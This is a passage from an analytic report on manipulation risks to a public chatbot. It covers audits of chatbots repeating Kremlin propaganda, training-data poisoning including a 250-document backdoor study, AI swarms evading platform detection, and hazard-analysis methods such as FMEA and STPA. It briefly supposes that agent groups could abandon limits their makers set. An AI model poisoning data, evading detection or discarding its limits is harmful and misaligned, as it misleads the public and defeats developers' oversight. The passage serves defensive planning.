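The best-studied case of planted web content is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, described the network in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (March 2025), which cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have very few visitors. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 a month. NewsGuard concludes that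 the sites are meant for search engines and AI systems rather than human readers.

NewsGuard's analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. They gave each chatbot every claim in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. Seven chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources, and 56 answers (12%) linked to them.

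*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported much lower rates. On 22 April 2025, the researchers ran each of 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers, about 1%, used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

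They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts meant to get past safety filters, and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The last criticism is partly right, since NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat urging caution. But trick prompts can't explain all the results, because four of the ten chatbots said yes when NewsGuard asked plainly whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

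The two studies differ greatly on how often chatbots repeated false claims (34% against 5%), but much less on how often they cited the Pravda network (12% against 8%). The gap in repeated claims therefore seems to come more from what the researchers asked and how they marked the answers than from how often the chatbots came across Pravda pages.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Three of their prompts concerned well-known false claims that the press had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers cited Pravda. Five prompts matched obscure claims from Pravda stories, and 20 of the 160 answers cited it. The other 14 citations came from five prompts borrowed from NewsGuard. If the network's flood of articles had changed the models generally, an effect called "grooming", citations should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

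This is reasonable evidence, but the 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, so they cover very few topics. The researchers call the study preliminary and say they can't rule out that the chatbots invented some of the false answers or that a campaign was targeting data voids. Data voids and deliberate planting can also operate together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, attributes some failures to laundered stories that chatbots happen to pick up and others to direct attempts to corrupt the chatbots.

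### What the 2026 audits add

Researchers ran larger audits in 2026. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports on Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers matched Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. In the study's preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), they criticize earlier audits for using few questions, not making clear how they chose them, and ignoring the uncertainty in models' answers.

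The British think tank Demos studied a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation. According to Euronews (2026), the researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles. *AI Manipulation*, a page on the website of Carl Miller, one of the researchers, gives a headline figure of 16.6% of 3,000 answers from five models. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), this is the share of answers that supported or amplified the claims, while another 31% used them without mentioning their source and 52% refuted them.

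The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and the mainstream press had barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated such claims in about 70% of 128 answers, including answers that named the source or doubted the claim. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers.

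| Audit | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 450 from ten chatbots | 34% repeated the claim, some with a caveat |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, mostly on obscure claims | 416 from four chatbots | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, in *AI Manipulation*, 2026 | 50 claims from one Russian front organisation | 3,000 from five models | 17% supported or amplified the claim |
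| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from two models | About 70% repeated the claim, and 20–34% presented it as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from five models | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

The low and high rates can both be right. Suppose the example chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day about Ukraine, of which 9,900 concern well-covered events and 100 concern claims that appear only on propaganda sites. If it repeats propaganda as fact in 1% of its answers about the well-covered events and 30% of its answers about the obscure claims, it gives 99 and 30 such answers a day, or about 1.3% of the total. An auditor who samples ordinary questions will report a rate near 1%, and an auditor who looks for data voids will report a rate near 30%.

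Alyukov and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that most people are unlikely to see such an answer, since a user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. The example chatbot has less protection because it replies in public to anyone who tags it, so the people who planted a story can ask about it themselves and circulate the answer. A developer who estimates the risk only from ordinary users' questions will miss this.

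GDI tested blocking known propaganda sites, with mixed results. Blocking 191 sites cut the number of Claude's answers that had those sites in their search results from 30 out of 34 to 1, but the number that agreed with the false claim did not clearly change (10 and 13 out of 34, too few to show a difference). NewsGuard had warned of this problem in 2025, because the network keeps adding domains and copies claims that other sites also publish. A chatbot can help readers more by telling them who is making a claim and whether anyone else has confirmed it. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

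When asked the same question eight times, Mistral sometimes answered that there was no evidence that Russia had taken the village and sometimes stated as fact that it had. A developer therefore can't tell from one answer whether a chatbot is reliable on a question. If a chatbot gives a false answer one time in eight, a tester has a 12.5% chance of seeing a false answer by asking once and about a 74% chance by asking ten times.

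Chatbots may also have improved since the first audits. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported a 24% failure rate on Pravda claims, counting both repeated claims and failures to respond. The March figure, counted the same way, was 52%, though the two audits may not have used the same claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported in August that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false claims from foreign states, and that the AI summaries above search results did so less often. The example chatbot's short public replies may resemble those summaries more than they resemble a long private conversation.

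Businesses, like foreign governments, have a reason to influence what chatbots retrieve. *AI Manipulation* reports that more than 50 companies help clients get their content cited in AI answers, in a market worth about $1 billion in 2025. A developer is therefore likely to encounter the same techniques on questions about mattresses or insurance.

### Planted text in training data

Blocking a website from a chatbot's searches does not remove what the model has already learned from it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, looked for propaganda in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

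DFRLab expects this to skew future models, but its own tests leave that uncertain. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could write the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed biological weapons laboratories, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian site, although Common Crawl held almost 10,000 of that site's pages. Common Crawl also archived many pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, without any text, because the text loaded only in a browser.

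The researchers could not properly test the Pravda articles because the network published most of them after Llama's training data ended in December 2023. A model that can complete an RT article has memorised it, but a chatbot built on that model will not necessarily assert what the article claims.

The laboratory evidence comes from a study that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. DFRLab reports that as few as 250 planted documents could compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant across models of several sizes, even though the larger models were trained on far more text. This suggests that adding training data does not dilute the effect of a fixed number of bad documents, as developers could have hoped before the study.

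It is misleading to compare the 250 planted documents with the 40,000 archived Pravda articles, which are 160 times as many, by number alone. The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase, and nothing else in the training data contradicted this. An article claiming that Ukraine hosts weapons laboratories competes with other articles that deny it. The study shows that a few documents can plant a hidden response to a trigger, but it does not show that they can change what a model says about a war. The largest model in the study was also about a thirtieth of the size of the Llama model that DFRLab tested.

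Developers can filter the text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network. A developer who builds the example chatbot on someone else's model can't do this, but can ask the supplier what it filtered out.

### Other AI agents and malicious swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated the same messages on fixed schedules, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm could give each account its own slang and posting times, test many versions of a message and keep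 the ones that worked.

Most of their argument concerns harm to democracy, which they present as conditional on how platforms rank posts, earn money and moderate. For a chatbot developer, a swarm would mainly reduce the labor needed for the other kinds of manipulation. The 2,000 accounts in the ratings example would no longer need 2,000 people to run them, or even a small office of people switching between them. A swarm could also fill the web with invented discussion that later models train on.

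There is less evidence that such swarms are already in use. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, asserts in *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) that adversaries already deploy complex AI-driven systems that adopt personas and mimic human behaviour. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. Both statements can be true if people still run the systems that NATO StratCom COE describes. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect such hybrids to come first, with people providing strategy and local knowledge and models providing translation, variety and volume.

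The lack of evidence for autonomous swarms is harder to interpret than usual, because a well-run swarm would look like a crowd of unconnected people. But the same reasoning could be used to justify believing in any number of hidden swarms. A planner can reasonably treat the hybrid campaign as the main case and the autonomous swarm as a harder variant to test against.

Researchers have better evidence for the simpler practice of using AI to write propaganda. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) used a language model to search 84 websites for traces of the instructions given to an AI writer, and found them on 50. One article contained a note confirming that it had portrayed Vladimir Putin positively. A chatbot that retrieves such a page is reading another model's output, even though the two systems never exchange a message.

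Claims about direct contact between agents still rest mostly on argument rather than observation. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that groups of agents could develop shared norms and then abandon the limits their makers set, either spontaneously or because an adversary pushed them. A more pressing danger for the example chatbot is that other bots repeat its guess and it treats the repetition as confirmation. This can happen by accident, or a group could start it deliberately.

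### Signals to monitor

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues recommend looking for patterns that independent people are unlikely to produce, rather than judging whether each post is true. They admit that genuine protest movements also act in sudden bursts, and that attackers will learn to imitate them. The table applies their advice to the example chatbot and includes an innocent explanation for each signal.

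| Route | Signal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation | Many accounts with little history ask about the same obscure claim within a few hours | A news story has just broken |
| Ratings | A few accounts supply a large share of the ratings on a topic, or the ratings differ sharply from those in a random sample | Some users care about the topic and rate everything |
| Retrieved pages | Several sites carry nearly the same text, and no established outlet reports the claim | Local papers have printed the same press release |
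| Training data | Documents from one group of domains increase suddenly | A newspaper has put its archive online |
| AI agents | Accounts reply within seconds at all hours, or a cited page leads back to the chatbot's own earlier reply | An openly automated service is quoting the chatbot |

Planners should compare these figures by language as well as by topic. Greene and Shapiro also tested models on questions about voting in the 2026 US election, and every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. A developer who monitors only the English replies may miss the weaker Spanish ones.

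When coordinated accounts are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose a million accounts use the chatbot and 2,000 of them are coordinated. A detector that catches 90% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 1,800 coordinated accounts and 9,980 innocent ones, so only about 15% of the accounts it flags will be coordinated. The developer should therefore respond first with measures that do little harm if the flag is wrong, such as leaving ratings from flagged accounts out of the next update, and ban accounts only after someone has looked at them.

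Before launch, the developer can use experiments with simulated crowds to test whether the signals would detect a campaign. EU law already requires the largest platforms to analyse automated exploitation of their services. The developer also has to decide before launch what to record, because nobody will be able to compute most of these signals when a campaign begins unless the chatbot's logs link each rating to an account and each reply to the pages it drew on.

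## Hazard analysis on paper

Before deciding what a chatbot's logs should record, a developer has to work out how an attack or an accident could unfold. Developers can do much of this on paper, using a description of the chatbot and the people around it. Threat modelling starts with people who might want to cause harm, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) with the chatbot's parts, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) with the decisions that are supposed to keep the chatbot under control.

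### Threat modelling

Threat modelling comes from computer security. The team lists who might attack the product, what they want, what resources they have and what access the product gives them. For the example chatbot, the list might begin like this.

| Actor | Aim | Means | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners against a vaccine | Make the chatbot's answers about it vaguer | 200 volunteers and a group chat | Rating buttons |
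| A fraudster | Send a bank's customers to a false helpline | One web page and some knowledge of search engines | Pages the chatbot retrieves |
| A politician's rival | Bury discussion of the politician's posts | 500 automated accounts | Public tags |
| A contractor with a grudge | Change how much the ratings count | Knowledge of the training system | Internal tools |

Most of the remedies are in the last column because the developer can change what campaigners are able to do with the rating buttons, but not what they want. The table includes the contractor because a team that pictures attackers as strangers may forget its own staff.

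The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide also known as NIST AI 800-1, recommends that developers write a list of threat profiles before training a model. Each profile names the actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, how much the model's abilities matter to each task, and the resulting harm. Profiles list the tasks separately because a model usually helps with only some of them. Someone planning a chemical attack, for example, also needs materials and equipment.

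The vaccine campaigners have to recruit 200 people, find the chatbot's replies about the vaccine, vote down the accurate ones and wait for the next update. Then they can share the vaguer answers as proof that even the chatbot has doubts. The draft guide treats the model mainly as the attacker's tool, but here it is the target, so the developer should ask which of these tasks depend on the chatbot's design. All but recruiting and finding the replies do, and the plan fails if the developer stops training on ratings or takes them only from a random sample of readers.

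The institute also tells developers to count only the risk that a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. The campaigners can already post whatever they like about the vaccine, so the added risk is that people who don't follow the campaigners would get a hesitant answer from a chatbot that looks neutral.

The guide is voluntary and appears to still be a draft. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute, released the second version in January 2025 after more than 70 experts commented on the first. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* shows that consultation closed on 15 March 2025 and lists the comments as still being processed. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still describes the guide as a draft.

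It also covers only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had asked the institute to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. The second draft has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse but none on chatbots, so a chatbot developer can use the format but has to supply the content.

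Threat modelling misses failures that nobody wants. A list of attackers would not have included the users whose ratings helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, at first for military technology. A team lists what each part of a product or step of a process is supposed to do, then the ways it could go wrong. For each of these failure modes, the team records the effect, the cause and any control that might catch it, and scores severity, occurrence and detectability from 1 to 10. The detectability scale is reversed, so a 10 means the team would almost certainly not notice the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first.

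In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) looked for failure modes by asking whether each function might not happen at all, happen only partly, happen too much, or have an unintended effect. The example chatbot's rating buttons might record nothing, miss the ratings of readers with older phones, or count one click several times. They might also work perfectly while 200 people coordinate their votes.

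The table scores that last failure and three others.

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated ratings make answers about a vaccine vaguer | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| The chatbot is rude to a user | 3 | 8 | 3 | 72 |
| It gives the wrong closing time for a pharmacy | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| It tells someone who has taken an overdose not to call an ambulance | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |

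In the first two rows, coordinated ratings score three times as high as rude replies. They are rarer, but they could affect people's health and they look like ordinary ratings. Without the scores, staff might well fix rude replies first, because they see complaints about them every day.

The last two rows show the flaw in multiplying the scores, which ranks a reply that could kill someone below a wasted trip to the pharmacy. The dangerous reply scores low partly because a filter for words about overdoses would flag almost every such conversation, but a flag that staff read an hour later does not help the person who has taken the pills.

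Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain the mathematical error. The scores are ranks, which put failures in order without measuring the distances between them. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad, so the product of three such scores has no clear meaning. The 1,000 possible combinations yield only 120 different products, with none between 900 and 1,000. The rude reply's 72 can come from 24 combinations, including 9×8×1, which would be a frequent and nearly catastrophic failure that the developer always notices.

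A one-point disagreement also changes the product by different amounts depending on which score is disputed. For coordinated ratings, one more point for severity raises the product from 224 to 256, while one more point for occurrence raises it to 280.

Guidelines from the car industry replace the multiplication with a lookup table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority. Hospital staff used both approaches in *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization on Optimizing Microbiological Specimen*, which gives 125 as the conventional threshold for corrective action. With that threshold, the developer of the example chatbot would have to act on the coordinated ratings but not on the overdose reply. A developer could instead write its own table in which any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 blocks the launch, however rare.

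Better arithmetic does not help with failures that the team never lists. In 2009, two teams at English teaching hospitals applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics. Shebl and colleagues compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the hospitals' records. The teams' scores for how often failures happen also had little relation to how often staff had reported them. Staff probably leave many errors unreported, so the records are a weak check on those scores. They are a better check on whether the lists were complete, because the omitted doses did happen and neither team had listed them. Chatbot developers can avoid the same mistake by reading complaints about their current product before they start the analysis.

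Teams need to set aside time for hazard analysis. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's hospital care proposed 19 topics over six months and completed eight. They dropped seven of the other 11 because participants had no time.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an adaptation of the method for AI, called "AI-FMEA", that covers causes outside the model, such as attackers, poor change control and changes in the documents a system retrieves. Where several AI agents interact, it adds communication failures and collective behaviour that no single agent would show. It also matches each failure mode with a signal staff can observe, so the developer of the example chatbot would know what to log.

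### System-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson proposed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s, when accidents in which no part failed were becoming more common because of software. An STPA has four steps, and its results trace back to a list of losses that the team agrees on at the start.

A loss is anything of value to someone with a stake in the system that they would find it unacceptable to lose. For the example chatbot, the team might list the following:

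- L1: a person's life or health
- L2: an innocent person's reputation
- L3: the public's access to accurate information
- L4: the developer's reputation

The team then names the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- H1: the chatbot gives vague or false answers to questions about health (L1, L3, L4)
- H2: it answers questions about living people from posts that nobody has checked (L2, L4)

The *STPA Handbook* recommends no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should name a component or contain the word "unsafe". A hazard such as "the chatbot gives unsafe answers" doesn't specify what to prevent. Restating a hazard as a requirement gives a constraint, such as "the chatbot must answer questions about health clearly and accurately".

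In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Downward arrows represent control actions, and upward arrows represent feedback. The table gives part of the diagram for the example chatbot.

| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set targets and release dates | Training team | User numbers and average ratings |
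| Safety team | Set requirements for updates | Training team | Test results |
| Training team | Update the model from ratings | Model | Totals of thumbs-up and thumbs-down |

The third row shows a gap, because the training team learns how many people liked the replies but not who they were or whether they acted together.

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and found that AI components can also change roles. One system was a program that warns doctors of possible blood poisoning in premature babies. Its warnings are advice, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on them, the program in effect controls the doctors. The rating buttons change roles similarly. The developer added them to get feedback from readers, but once the model trains on the ratings, readers have some control over the model.

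The third step is to ask when each control action would create a hazard. Analysts consider four possibilities, which the table applies to "update the model from ratings".

| How the team acts | When this is dangerous |
|---|---|
| It does not update the model | Readers have correctly voted down a wrong answer about a medicine, and the chatbot keeps giving it (H1) |
| It updates the model | Most of the ratings on a health topic come from coordinated accounts (H1) |
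| It updates too early or too late | Staff have not yet compared the ratings with a random sample (H1) |
| It continues too long or stops too soon | Training goes on until pleasing readers outweighs accuracy (H1) |

In the fourth step, the team explains why competent people would do such a thing. For the second row, the training team may believe that the ratings come from independent readers, and it would have no reason to doubt this if its charts show only totals. It may have a rule to release an update whenever the average rating rises, and a campaign on one small topic would hardly move that average. The safety team's limit on group voting may have arrived a week late. The right decision may also have no effect, for example if the training team excludes suspicious accounts but the training program reads an older copy of the data.

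These explanations become requirements. The training team needs charts by topic and account, the safety team has to send its limit before training begins, and someone has to check which data the program actually read.

In the first of these explanations, every component works. The buttons record every click, training makes highly rated answers more likely, and each of the 200 accounts may belong to a real person with a sincere opinion. The handbook describes a similar case, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensitive sensors on the spacecraft's legs gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) presents the crash as a control loop in which misleading feedback produces a false belief, and the belief produces a command that would have been right on the ground. Updating from ratings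 is likewise right if readers vote independently.

The FMEA above also listed coordinated ratings, but only because the team had already thought of them. Someone who asks how a rating button can fail will think first of buttons that don't work. In STPA the analyst has to ask when a correctly executed update would be dangerous, which leads more directly to asking where the ratings came from.

According to the handbook, in every comparison with older methods, STPA has found all the scenarios they found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and for some of the comparisons they refer readers to talks at MIT's workshops on it. The claim about cost is particularly doubtful, since *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) treats cost as the main obstacle to using the method.

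### Aids written for chatbots

FMEA and STPA were developed for machinery, so they contain no list of things that chatbots get wrong. In 2021, Dinan and colleagues offered a list of three dangerous patterns as part of their framework for releasing conversational models. A chatbot can produce harmful content itself, as Tay did. It can go along with a user's harmful remarks, a pattern they named after Eliza, an early chatbot that echoed what people typed. It can act as an expert when someone's safety is at stake. In one example, a person taking the painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that they could drink until then, a mistake that could have been fatal.

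A team using these patterns to plan for the example chatbot would look for abuse of footballers, praise for a user who stops taking a medicine, and confident medical advice. The patterns would not lead the team to check the rating buttons, because all three describe what a chatbot says in a conversation. Dinan and colleagues also left leaks of personal information outside their main scope. They did not expect their categories to be complete, and defined safety as the ability of users, developers and technology to anticipate new threats together.

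Leon Derczynski, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed RiskCards in 2023. Each card describes how one risk leads to harm, where it belongs in existing lists of harms, and which prompts and outputs illustrate it. A team picks the cards that suit its product and adds new ones. The cards make it easy for developers to share knowledge, but separate cards do not show how risks combine, for instance when a sycophantic model also learns from ratings.

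MITRE has since published its automated measures of bad replies, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon have turned their three case studies into PHASE, a step-by-step guide to using STPA on AI. In PHASE, analysts study how people build and use the system, not just the model, because developers control the data and the design but have little control over what the model learns from them. The three researchers suggest starting with two to six hazards, and ask analysts to list social harms, such as loss of privacy, alongside injuries and poor performance.

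### Trials on machine-learning systems

People who work on AI risk in companies liked the structure of FMEA and STPA but doubted that their employers would accommodate it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports the first impressions of 30 practitioners at six companies, gathered in the summer of 2022. None had expertise in safety engineering. They heard a five-minute introduction to each method, illustrated with a car tire or a surgical technique, and discussed it for about ten minutes. One product manager called the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at". A researcher said of future social risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely", which makes it hard to score occurrence from 1 to 10.

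Participants also wondered how either method could work for a model with no defined use, or with very many uses. This is a serious problem for the supplier of a general-purpose language model, but less serious for the developer of the example chatbot, which does one thing on one platform, even if people can ask it about anything.

*Beyond the ML Model* went further and carried out the analyses, on a product that makes images from text. The researchers first held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who built, evaluated or managed such systems. They then did an FMEA and an STPA on each of three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and an artist's use of the product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented. All six analyses therefore took the lead author 60 to 72 hours, or less than two working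 weeks, not counting the workshops and interviews.

The researchers found more than 50 possible failures and hazards without knowing the details of the model. Some were familiar, such as filters that let sexual images through, but others were new as far as they knew. One was that a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. The product would then fail to recognise words used by artists from those groups. Both methods revealed this hazard, but only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the ethics team sending its requirements too late for anyone to build the filter.

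The study shows that a small team can produce a long, varied list in a reasonable time, but not how many of the predicted failures occurred or how many real ones the list missed. The researchers checked their findings against published work and acknowledge that predictions of future failures are hard to validate. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, so experts might have found more.

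The three case studies behind PHASE suggest that learning about the system takes longer than filling in the tables. To study an insulin pump that adjusts its own doses, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. In all three cases, retraining, updates or wider use could lead to harm by changing the system faster than its safeguards. Conventional STPA gives this little attention because analysts usually apply it to systems with fixed abilities. If the example chatbot's limit on group voting relies on English topic labels, the unchanged limit may stop working when the developer adds Spanish. The team would need to repeat the analysis after each such change.

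Language models could make repeated analyses less work, but they add hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presents an STPA tool that uses a language model, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The tool could, for example, email a report while validation errors were unresolved, or someone could steer its results by tampering with the description of the system being analysed. A developer who uses such a tool should record the description, the instructions and the model version, or nobody will be able to tell why two analyses differ.

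### What the diagram leaves out

Analysts can find failures only in the system they have described. If the team draws everyone who rates replies as a single box labelled "readers", the diagram cannot show that 200 of them know each other. The second row of the table of dangerous updates therefore depended partly on the team already suspecting organised groups. *Beyond the ML Model* states that the results depend heavily on how analysts map the system. In their work on PHASE, Rismani and colleagues add that arrows for control and feedback represent social influence poorly. Such arrows would not easily show readers copying each other's votes, or two companies' bots citing each other's guesses.

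Defenders of the methods reply that a written omission is easier to catch than an unwritten one. If the list of losses leaves out people who never use the chatbot, such as a schoolteacher, a reviewer can quickly notice and ask about them. An informal discussion leaves no record to review. This is a good argument for writing the analysis down, but the reviewer can catch an omission only if they know about something the team forgot.

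*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a formal way of writing loss scenarios once the diagram is drawn, partly so that reviewers can check whether the scenarios are complete. Reviewers might find, for example, that nobody considered late feedback to the training team. But if the diagram leaves out other companies' bots, the scenarios can cover everything in it and still not mention them.

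Incident reports are a better check on the diagram itself. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) draws failure modes from public reports of real incidents. Such reports rarely identify which component or decision was at fault, but a team can check whether its diagram can represent each incident. The team can also compare its past risk assessments with what similar models went on to do, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft suggests. Over several launches, this would show which kinds of failure the team tends to miss.

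Rismani and colleagues also recommend having a diverse group of analysts compare their lists. If the analysts work separately, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes they all missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. Suppose one analyst finds 30 failure modes and another finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second analyst found 18 of the first analyst's 30, or 60%. If the second analyst also found 60% of all failure modes, the total is 24 divided by 0.6, or 40. Together the two found 36, so about 4 remain.

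The estimate is too low if the teams tend to miss the same hazards, because their lists then overlap more than independent teams' lists would. Two teams from the same company that both drew "readers" as a single box could list nearly the same hazards and conclude that they had missed very few. At least one team should therefore include people from outside the company, such as a teacher or a platform moderator. Some researchers have even asked members of the public to write the scenarios.

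## Studies of people and language models asked to imagine harms

A team whose diagram shows everyone who rates replies as a single box has not imagined that some raters might act together. Boyarskaya and colleagues call such lapses failures of imagination, a term they take from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who contrasted them with failures of nerve, in which forecasters can't accept that something entirely new is possible. They worry less about failures of nerve, because people already expect AI to solve almost any problem. They think failures of imagination matter more than before, because research now turns into products so quickly.

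Boyarskaya and colleagues offer this explanation of unforeseen harms as a conjecture, and the 35 conference papers they read only partly support it. One group wrote that if their method failed, it might confuse engineers but would have no negative ethical or social consequences. They may have been unable to think of any, or may have left some out to help the paper get accepted. Boyarskaya and colleagues note that some authors treated the statement as a sales pitch. A workshop can help staff think of harms, but it won't help those who expect trouble for mentioning them.

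Boyarskaya and colleagues warn that general checklists can narrow what people imagine. They recommend asking who a particular product affects, what it lets each of those people do, and how and when harm could follow. The people affected may not be users, such as academics whom students rate on a website. Asking what the example chatbot lets people do would show that readers can change the model through the rating buttons, while a falsely accused teacher can't. Boyarskaya and colleagues also want developers to question their belief that the technology is beneficial, and to involve affected people and outside experts such as social workers while the design can still change.

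### Stories written by the public

Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, asked people in the US to write a short story about the future impact of personal chatbots. Participants first read about what chatbots can do and where they fall short, for example on accuracy and privacy. Each story needed a time and place, characters with goals, and events leading to a good or bad impact. Stories had to be at least 1,000 characters long, and the researchers promised a $2 bonus for the best tenth. Afterwards, participants explained why the impacts mattered to them. The survey took 45 minutes on average.

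Of the 135 people recruited, 15 wrote about something other than personal chatbots. Another 14 withdrew after the researchers questioned them about stories that a detection program had flagged as probably written by AI. The researchers developed categories of impact from the remaining 106 stories and counted how many stories contained each.

| Impact | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
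| Undesirable | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

The writers were about equally hopeful and fearful for individuals, but for society they described harms five times as often as benefits. They wrote about people losing their creativity, jobs or contact with other people. Many of these harms can occur without a malfunction, for example when a chatbot gives excellent advice but leaves its user lonelier.

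Some ideas came from only one writer, for example that chatbots would lead people to abandon religion or that isolation would lower the birth rate. The researchers value these rare ideas as much as the common ones, and suggest following them up with the groups concerned, such as religious communities. The same approach makes sense for launch planning, because a team needs only one person to think of a serious failure.

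The study provides weak evidence about how people's backgrounds affect what they imagine. Undesirable impacts appeared in 59% of stories by White writers and 44% of stories by others, a statistically significant difference after the researchers adjusted for age, income, interest in AI and other factors. Writers who had experienced discrimination at least sometimes described desirable impacts less often than other writers (39% compared with 51%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested nine characteristics against two outcomes, and one of the 18 tests was significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about one should look significant even if background makes no difference. The researchers call the results exploratory and say the sample was too small for this analysis.

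### Comparing experts with the public

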